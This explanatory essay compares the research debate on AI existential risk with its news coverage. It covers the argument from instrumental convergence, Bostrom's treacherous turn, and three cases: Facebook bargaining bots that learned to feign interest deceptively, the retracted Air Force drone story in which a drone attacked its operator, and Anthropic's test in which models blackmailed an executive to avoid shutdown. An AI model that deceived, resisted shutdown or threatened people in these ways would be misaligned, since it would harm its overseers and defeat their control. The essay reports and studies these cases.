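# AI risk warnings and the charge of hype: how the research debate compares with its media coverage

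## What researchers have argued about, and since when

Warnings about AI risk are claims that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Mathematicians and computer scientists have made such claims since the early 1950s, and colleagues have rejected them for about as long. For decades they debated the claims mostly in lectures, journals and, later, web forums. Since 2023 the debate has also taken place in newspapers, on television and in parliaments, where critics often call the warnings hype.

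Researchers call the most serious danger from AI an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio does this when he warns of the danger, and so does Aidan Gomez, who runs an AI company, when he objects to the attention it gets. A newspaper reader who sees the phrase "catastrophic risk" therefore cannot tell whether the speaker means a very bad cyberattack or human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject) would use "existential" only for extinction.

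### The core argument

The literature focuses mainly on two ways AI could lead to disaster. People could do the damage, by accident or on purpose, for instance by using an AI system to design a pathogen. Or the system itself could pursue goals that clash with human interests. The second possibility is more prominent in research, and it is the one that sounds like a film. The basic argument for it has four steps, and critics dispute each one.

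1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in nearly every field. Researchers call such a hypothetical system a superintelligence. Some add that it could arrive quickly, because a system that is good at designing AI could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same again. Critics doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence at all, or that self-improvement would run far before it met some limit.
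2. The aims of such a system may differ from the aims its developers intend. Making the two match is the problem of alignment. Its standard illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for and found that he could not eat it. Few people deny that present systems sometimes do things nobody wanted. The dispute is over whether that flaw would survive in a far more capable system: Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.
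3. A capable system may resist correction. This step rests on what philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. Whatever a system's final goal, certain intermediate goals help it along, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. A system that somebody has switched off achieves nothing, so it has a reason to avoid the switch. Critics answer that the drive to survive is a product of evolution, which engineers have no need to copy.
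4. People may then be unable to regain control, and the result could be catastrophic. A superintelligence would by definition out-plan the people trying to stop it. The usual objection is that people would have many chances to step in long before that point; Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, modest disagreements about the steps can become a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four steps a probability of 80 per cent, granted the earlier ones, ends up at about 41 per cent for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent ends up at about 6 per cent. Even 6 per cent would be an enormous chance of extinction by the standards that regulators apply to reactors or aircraft, so a person can doubt the argument and still want somebody to work on it.

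### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, raised the matter publicly in 1951. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) quotes two talks that he describes as BBC radio broadcasts. In one, aired on 15 May, Turing said people might be able to keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". In the other, he went further, saying that machines that did not die and could sharpen their wits on one another would soon outstrip their makers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

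Scholars dispute how seriously Turing meant this. Some biographers hear polite humour, while others see him as a Frankenstein. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire on intellectuals who feared for their standing, though he thinks Turing believed it was possible. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had already devoted a London lecture to attacking the idea of thinking machines in 1949, and he argued against Turing again when they appeared together on the BBC in January 1952.

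Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the worry a form much closer to today's. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, started from a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener reasoned that if a machine learns, its operator may lose track of how it reaches its conclusions, and that if it also acts faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory, set to maximise output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a military machine, trained on war games, that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really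 desire".

That sentence is step two of the core argument. Wiener leaves out the modern form of step three, in which machines resist correction. In his account, people are too slow to correct them.

Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" on the ground that a machine can put out only what someone has put into it. Four months later Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program of the day, replied in *Science* with that argument. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's (passage reproduced by Today in Science History). Good (1962) kept hearing a version of this at computing symposia, that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do except when it goes wrong, and already regarded it as a cliché. The objection is weaker today because developers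 now train systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and often cannot say why a system gives the answer it gives.

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper clipping from the period about Wiener, headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". U.S. News & World Report's interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, opens with the question of whether the whole idea is just science fiction. Wiener answered that there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand and that its root was intellectual laziness, a less dramatic and more defensible claim than the newspaper headline.

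The idea of runaway self-improvement comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. In the passage that later writers quote most, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any man, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction.

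For nearly thirty years few people took it up. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called the event the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a machine with superhuman intelligence. He then concluded that building one without first settling its aims would probably be disastrous, and turned the institute to that problem. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he warned readers above all against picturing an AI with human motives. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) places that chapter, together with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), at the intellectual root of the field now called AI safety.

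Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, combines Good's intelligence explosion with instrumental convergence in *Superintelligence*. He adds the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be wise or kind. The book also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its goal, and stops once it is strong. If that is possible, passing a safety test is weak evidence that a system is safe. This argument is hard to dismiss and just as hard to test, and much of the later complaint about speculation starts from ideas of this kind.

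### A community with its own institutions

Until about 2014, so few people worked on AI risk that they could nearly have met in one lecture room. They had Yudkowsky's institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005, a new centre at Cambridge and the web forum LessWrong. Most AI researchers paid them no attention, perhaps partly because of their own field's record of predictions. Some of its founders in the 1950s had expected machines that could think as well as humans within a couple of decades, but a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997.

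The change was quick. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the landmark. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016, and several thousand AI researchers signed principles from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical worries into engineering ones. The five problems in the 2016 paper included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and safe exploration, which means letting a system try things without doing serious damage.

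The fullest study of how this group gained influence is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), by five researchers who worked together at Princeton. It describes the group as an "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It dates the community's beginnings to the early 2000s and traces its ideas to three overlapping sources: the study of existential risk; effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time; and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future deserves great moral weight now. It then examines four places where the community recruits members and forms its beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with the example of a student who joins a campus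 group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums, and one day notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what the media and lawmakers think about AI.

Funding came from within the same network. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for a large round of grants through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed and colleagues note that the community continued after the fund's collapse.

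This account explains how an idea outside the mainstream could reach governments within a few years of 2014. It also gives a reason for caution. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to describe close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence over policy. When people who read the same forums and rely on the same funders agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. But an argument's origins do not refute it, and the study does not set out to test whether the four steps hold. Insiders also disagree more than an outsider might suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with people in the field, found them split on basic questions, and Kelsey Piper, in a guide to the field for the magazine Asterisk, reported strong disagreements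 among researchers who had been immersed in it for over a decade.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, hold the most extreme view. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. They say developers grow such systems by training rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can choose what goals the systems end up with. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners without calories. They propose an international ban. The book divided even their own circle. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by one self-described rationalist to a review by another, mentions critics from the same milieu who fought Yudkowsky and Soares over everything from scaling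 laws to the speed of neurons.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think the danger from AI is serious, but they are uncertain how large it is, and neither claims to know that disaster is coming. Both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern neural networks, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, and that this ignorance is itself a reason to act. In surveys, researchers' answers for p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, range from almost zero to almost one.

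Yann LeCun, who shared that Turing Award, rejects the scenarios. He has argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that language models lack the grasp of the physical world that human-level intelligence would need. He therefore denies step three of the core argument and, for present methods, step one. The psychologist Gary Marcus, also a sceptic about extinction, shares the doubt about language models but wants strict regulation of the companies that sell them.

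The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru give priority to the power of AI firms and the present harms they are responsible for, meaning damage AI already does or is plainly about to do, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job loss. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the safety movement back to eugenics through a chain of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts this genealogy. Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. An essay in Prospect on the alarm of September 2026 states the position most plainly in saying that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the numbers and probabilities. A better estimate of the risk will not persuade someone who holds that view, which is one reason the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments.

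### Four charges in one word

Three terms from the study of media and science help to sort the dispute. A frame is the angle a news story takes on an issue, which makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. When a researcher resigns from an AI company, one reporter can write about a danger and another about a publicity stunt, and both can have their facts right. Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of coverage an issue gets has on how important people think it is, whatever they believe about it. Boundary work, a term from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, is the effort to mark some claims as science and others as outside it. Samuel did this in 1960 when he wrote that disagreeing with him meant believing in magic.

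Hype means claims about a technology's power, for good or ill, that go beyond the evidence and attract attention or money. A prediction of doom can therefore be hype as easily as a sales pitch can, and the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" covers criticism that borrows its premises from the pitch. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that doomsday scenarios resemble hypes because both involve a shrinking window for action and a great deal of media attention. But the same would be true of an accurate warning about a real emergency. Hype differs from such a warning by going beyond the evidence, though people who use the word often mean something else, and it can carry four different charges.

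1. The warning resembles fiction. Prospect follows the story of the rebellious creation from *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots to the *Terminator* films. A resemblance may explain why an image grips people. It does not identify a faulty step in the argument.
2. The warning serves the speaker. Gebru has objected that some of the people who sound the alarm invest heavily in AI companies. A motive of that sort is a good reason to check a claim, and the charge fits a chief executive better than it fits Hinton, who gave up his post.
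3. The warning lacks evidence. Mitchell called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, found many bold claims with little to support them. Only this charge bears directly on whether the warning is true.
4. The warning displaces more urgent matters. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch has urged people to concentrate on known problems, such as biased outputs and the loss of privacy, ahead of speculative ones. The charge could be correct even if the warning were true, since newspapers have limited space and legislators limited time. It could also be wrong even if the warning were false, because it is a claim about where attention goes, and researchers can measure that.

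## How a research claim changes on its way into the news

Few people outside the field read the papers, test reports and forum posts in which researchers argue about AI risk. They read news stories instead. A press officer or campaigner presents a claim, a reporter writes it up, an editor adds a headline, and editors elsewhere copy the result. Sometimes a fact-checker then reviews it. Each of these people has to shorten the claim, so the final version can be badly wrong even if nobody lied.

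### From the source to the correction

How much of a claim can get lost in reporting depends on its source. A research paper sets out the conditions of an experiment at length. An open letter is usually short so that people with different reasons can sign it, and readers cannot tell from the signatures whether a signer fears extinction or fraud. A resignation post, like the one Jacob Coxon published when he left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, contains a conclusion but little of the reasoning, so a reporter can quote it accurately and still pass on very little.

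Next, companies and campaigners package the claim for the public. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, complained in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) that corporate laboratories promoted their breakthroughs in a way most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming. He meant the articles that technology companies publish about their own research, which look like journalism but make little effort to be objective. Facebook was advertising at the time for an "AI editor" to run campaigns about its advances. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies technology coverage and fiercely criticizes the safety movement, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the movement's members have lately moved from talk of "human extinction" to the more palatable language of national security. Packaging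 tends to omit the part of a test's set-up that makes its result look ordinary.

Editors then choose among the packaged claims by news values, rough criteria such as novelty, conflict, threat and a famous name. Weiss-Blatt collected two examples of threat attracting readers. Steve Rose of the Guardian said his article on worst-case AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases, and Ian Hogarth said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. These are writers' remarks about single articles, and Rose has deleted his, so they prove little about readers in general. But Ryan Heath, then a journalist at Axios, told her the pattern did not surprise him. He also defended reporting bad news on the grounds that congratulating a company holds nobody to account.

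The need for novelty also distorts coverage, though less noticeably. A claim that researchers have disputed since 1960 is not news, so a reporter needs a recent event to connect it to, and the coverage leaves out how old the claim is. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off public alarm when the claims in the researcher's posts were not new.

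A news story framed as a conflict needs two sides. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published two essays, one "from each side". Nate Soares argued that the threat was real, and Marx gave the sceptic's answer in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus fit neither side because their views lie between the two.

An editor usually writes the headline and has room for about a dozen words. Qualifiers such as "in a test" or "by one researcher's estimate" take up that space and make the headline less dramatic. Headlines and articles also blur time spans. Marx opens by telling readers they have probably heard "we might just have 10 years left". An Anthropic researcher had put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which is alarming but doesn't mean that only 10 years are left.

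Other outlets rewrite the story, often from the first article rather than its source. Their versions then omit whatever the first reporter left out, and ten articles that rest on one look like ten confirmations. A correction, if anyone makes one, changes only the page it appears on, so the copies keep the error.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech taught chatbots to haggle. Two players see the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and have to agree, in typed English, who gets which. Each has a private list of the objects' point values, which add up to ten, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers first trained a program to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning,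 in which the program practised against a second program and was adjusted to favour whatever had earned it points.

The part that became famous takes up a sentence or two of the paper. The team adjusted only one of the two programs during practice, because "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". The programs earned points for good deals but not for good English, so when both could change, their use of words drifted. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a program might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an object. The team also mixed in further rounds of imitation, and ended up with chatbots that could bargain with people in English.

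Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal?*, appeared on 14 June 2017. It repeats the same sentence about divergence from human language but adds the clause "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating", which presents a nuisance in training as something the programs made.

For a month, reporters wrote about the bots with more curiosity than fear. The Atlantic reported on 20 June that the bots had begun "communicating in a non-human language", and its reporter asked a linguist whether this counted as language. His answers appear in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He thought it was probably nothing like a new human language, and he called the bots' communication "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident". On 14 July Fast Company's design site, Co.Design, ran a longer article under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't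 Understand. Should We Stop It?" The article explained that the programmers had forgotten to reward plain English and had then required it. Slashdot shared the article under the headline *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, which left out the question.

A quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg then revived the story. Musk told American state governors on 15 July that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces how outlets then copied the story from one another. On 29 July the website Inquisitr took the bots' garbled exchange from the Co.Design article and connected it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr,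 the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. Those outlets were four steps removed from the Co.Design reporter, the only one in the chain known to have spoken to the researchers.

IANS also made the story more dramatic by getting the order of events wrong. It placed the incident a few days after the quarrel, but Facebook had published the research a month before the quarrel. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* opens with Musk's insult, then reports that the company shut the system down because "things got out of hand". In Britain, the Sun asked whether machines were taking over. Australia's Seven News called the incident an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) quotes viral headlines,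 including one in which Facebook's engineers "panic, pull plug on AI".

The news stories kept the paper's account of the programs drifting from English but left out the cause, the date and the purpose of the experiment, and they added panic. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still going. His team had stopped the runs in which the programs misused English, changed the reward and carried on. By the press's standard, he said, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. The press had invented the motive, but "shut down" was partly true. The Co.Design writer, who agreed that Facebook had only reprogrammed the bots, told Sneha that this probably meant shutting them down for a moment.

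The corrections were weak. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a 31 July post, but Sneha found no statement from Facebook itself. TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017), which repeats the Independent's version, was still online under that headline in 2024.

The reporters also passed over the finding most relevant to the safety debate, which appears in none of the headlines that Sneha and The Logical Indian collected. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their programs sometimes feigned interest in an object worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Nobody had programmed this tactic; the programs learned it because it earned points. The paper's word for this, "deceive", is a strong one for a small program that had learned which sentences earn points when bargaining over items such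 as hats, but a system that finds a dishonest route to its goal without instruction is close to what alignment researchers worry about.

### The drone that killed its operator

Journalists gradually departed from an accurate source in the chatbot story, but in the drone story they repeated a source's error.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarised the conference for the society's website in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and Willison (2023) reproduced the passage that caused controversy. The passage describes "one simulated test" of a drone that had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final permission. According to the summary, training had rewarded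 the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated a refusal as an obstacle and attacked the operator. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". He said that when the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to restrain it.

Anyone who knew the safety literature would have recognised the story, which combines reward hacking with resistance to correction almost too neatly. The BBC found that a number of defence and AI experts were very sceptical of it. An actual test would still have been important news, because it would have added an observation to what had long been an argument.

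Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* spread the story worldwide. The headline says that the test was simulated, but only at the very end, and this was not enough to prevent misunderstanding. On the evening of 1 June, the editors put quotation marks around "Kills" and stressed that no human being had died. Shortly before one in the morning, they added the Air Force's denial. At 7:30, they added Hamilton's statement that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The three updates came quickly, within eleven hours. Jalopnik corrected its own earlier report just as plainly, with the headline *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

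Vice's new headline could not change the versions of the story already on social media. Hundreds of people shared a tweet that began "The Air Force trained an AI drone" and included the word "simulation" only in an attached screenshot, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, found an Instagram video claiming that the drone "had a mind of its own". Another Instagram post was a screenshot of Vice's original headline, and Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) responded to it with a screenshot of the new headline.

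The official explanations are not fully consistent. A spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) that Hamilton's remarks had probably been "taken out of context", while Hamilton said that he had misspoken. It is hard to see how missing context could explain his statement "We were training it in simulation" if no such training took place. Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from or check which simulations the Air Force had run, but it concluded that there was no evidence for the incident as first described.

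Hamilton added that the Air Force had no need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". The correction therefore withdrew the reported observation but left the argument as it was in May. Readers could no longer treat the drone story as proof of the danger, but they were also wrong if they took the retraction as proof that nothing of the kind can happen.

### Anthropic's blackmail test

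News reports about AI blackmail were mostly accurate. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. In one test the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair. In June 2025 Anthropic's report *Agentic Misalignment* extended the idea to 16 models from several developers. The target was now a fictional executive who planned to shut the system down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

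Anthropic reported these figures with caveats. Its researchers had deliberately closed off the milder options. They had also placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, which may have made the threat unusually obvious. They knew of no such case in real use, and they reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test.

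TechCrunch's headline in May was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained further down that the test involved a fictional company. Each word of the headlines is defensible, so an editor would have had nothing to retract, but the present tense makes the blackmail sound habitual, and TechCrunch's "engineers" sound like Anthropic's own staff. A reader who saw only the headlines would have taken a result from one contrived scenario for something the product does to the people who run it.

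Sceptics answered that a model given such a script is only continuing the story. That is a fair reason not to treat the 96 per cent figure as a forecast, but it is less reassuring when a model has access to a real mailbox, because a threat sent during role play would do the same harm as any other.

### Who supplies the claims

Anthropic ran the test, wrote it up and published the first version alongside a product launch, which is typical. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviewed research on AI news for the Reuters Institute in Oxford and concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take their claims at face value. He found that some articles are negative but that they do not set the overall tone, although technologists had complained to him in private of relentless negativity and an obsession with "killer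 robots". A company can also supply both flattering and alarming stories in the same week, since a system card describes both a model's strengths and its misbehaviour.

Advocacy groups provide journalists with open letters, reports and people to interview. Some of these groups are well funded. Weiss-Blatt points out that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies in Washington for strict regulation, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

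Outside money also pays for some of the reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career journalists and pays them while they work in established newsrooms. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and for years the largest funder of AI safety work. Tarbell says its funders have no say over stories. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network pays for investigations into how governments and companies use algorithms, which more often cover present harms. AI companies also fund journalism. In 2023, OpenAI announced $5 million for local news through the American Journalism Project, mainly so that newsrooms could try out its technology.

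A funder can influence coverage without editing any stories, by deciding which subjects have a reporter at all. A grant gives a newsroom an AI correspondent it could not otherwise afford, and the questions that correspondent's training starts with depend on the grant. None of this shows that journalists write what funders tell them to.

### Weiss-Blatt's criticism, and its limits

Weiss-Blatt complains that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe but leave out the communities that produced them, namely effective altruism and the rationalist movement that grew up around the forum LessWrong. Coverage rarely mentions the three men she names as these communities' biggest funders: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, until his exchange collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried. She wants reporters to ask, for every story about out-of-control AI, who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning, and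 who pays for the work.

Some of her evidence comes from the movement itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. If that is even roughly right, a reporter who quotes a safety campaigner and the head of an AI lab as two independent voices misleads readers, even if both quotations are accurate. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues described the same dense network, though they have no comparable quarrel with the movement.

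How much a source's ties matter depends on the kind of claim, and disclosing them does not settle whether the claim is true. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail experiments, so a researcher who distrusts the company can rerun them, and the company's motives then matter very little. A bare estimate of the chance of extinction rests on the judgement of whoever gives it, so readers have good reason to ask whom that person works for.

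Weiss-Blatt concedes part of this. She asks journalists only "to situate their warnings within the networks that produce them", not to denounce every claim. Elsewhere in the essay she is less careful, calling the catastrophe scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying any and adding that their validity hardly matters by now. She proposes her three questions for stories that evoke fear of AI, but they would be just as useful for stories in which an investor or a chip maker says there is nothing to fear.

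### Why the same reporter can be credulous and dismissive

A reporter who cannot judge an argument has to judge the person who makes it. That can go either way.

Credulous coverage treats everyone who builds AI as an authority on where it will lead. In *Prospect*, Ball gives the example of a *Newsnight* interview in September 2026. Hinton called a colleague's high estimate of the risk "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames a political and cultural discourse that is poorly equipped to criticise technologists. A good follow-up would have been to ask what the estimate was based on, but a presenter has to know roughly what a good answer would sound like to press the point.

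Some dismissive coverage reverses the rule that industry experience makes commentators more reliable. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in the New World, that working in the industry makes commentators "less reliable". This is a sensible warning about bias, but neither rule can settle who is right, because Hinton and Yann LeCun both worked for years at large technology companies and flatly contradict each other.

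Articles that dismiss the warnings can also misstate the claim. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the press of telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness", and describes Coxon's main fear as the false belief that software has "gone sentient". The line from Coxon that newspapers quoted is about "self-improving superintelligence" and does not mention sentience. The core argument does not depend on sentience either. The drone in Hamilton's tale feels nothing and only seeks points. Bode's other objections, about thin evidence and about who profits, do not depend on this mistake. But a reader of his article would believe that the warnings depend on conscious machines, much as a reader of the Sun in 2017 might have believed that Facebook had nearly built one.

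Sometimes a reporter can get the missing context with one phone call. The Register rang Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student who had worked at OpenAI, and he explained that programs left to work out their own signals commonly end up with something like Morse code, and that it was "nothing to be concerned about". One such call on 29 July 2017 could have stopped the chatbot panic. The blackmail test is harder to report, because three competent researchers may give three different answers, and the reporter then needs time and some training to explain why they differ. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, observes that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. A wholesale debunking also takes little work to write.

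### The research debate and the coverage compared

The table sets out where the two most often part company, with a case for each difference.

| What differs | In the research debate | In the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of a result | Lewis and colleagues saw a drift from English when both programs kept learning | Bots invented a secret language and engineers panicked |
| Choice of finding | The same programs learned to feign interest in worthless objects | The headlines were about garbled English |
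| Test, event or idea | Hamilton's drone was a thought experiment about a plausible failure | Vice first reported it as the outcome of an Air Force test |
| Meaning of a figure | Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs of one contrived scenario | A model "turns to blackmail" when engineers try to take it offline |
| Time span | One researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent | "10 years left", in the version that Marx expected readers to have heard |
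| Age of the claim | Wiener published the worry about machine purposes in 1960 | A resignation in 2026 made it news, which puzzled Ball in Prospect |
| Range of views | Positions run from near-certain doom through serious but uncertain concern to outright rejection | Zeteo printed one essay "from each side" |
| What the machine is like | A system needs goals and ability, not consciousness | A drone with "a mind of its own" in the video that Tuquero checked; "sentient" software in Bode |
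| Grounds for belief | Critics dispute particular steps of the argument | Working in the industry makes a speaker an authority on *Newsnight* and "less reliable" for Ball |

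## What studies of AI news coverage have measured

The Facebook chatbots, the rogue drone and the blackmail test are single cases, and other cases could have made the press look careful. To find out how newspapers usually cover AI, researchers use content analysis, which means systematically coding and counting what a body of texts contains. Their results seem to conflict, with some studies finding that the press passes on the industry's promises and others that it mostly warns about AI.

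### How to count what the news says

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched two databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They found 2,485 articles, too many to read closely, so they drew a random sample of 399 that preserved each newspaper's and each year's share of the total. The New York Times had published 1,475 of the 2,485 articles, so the sample largely reflects that newspaper's coverage.

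Coders then answer a fixed list of questions, called a codebook, about every article. Chuan and colleagues asked for the article's main topic, the risks and benefits it mentioned, how specifically it described them, its overall tone and the kinds of people it quoted. To test reliability, meaning whether ratings such as "negative tone" depended on who read the articles, three graduate students coded 40 of them. Their agreement averaged 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

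Newer studies have the coding done by a language model that can process tens of thousands of articles, and researchers compare a sample of its labels with their own. The usual score, F1, is high only if the model finds most of the relevant items and is mostly right about the ones it picks; a perfect score is 1. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), GPT-4o sorted reported harms into seven categories and scored 0.90. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same team gave it 31 categories, and it scored only 0.60 even after they had merged the categories into broader groups. They kept the six groups in which GPT-4o had identified at least 70 per cent of the cases.

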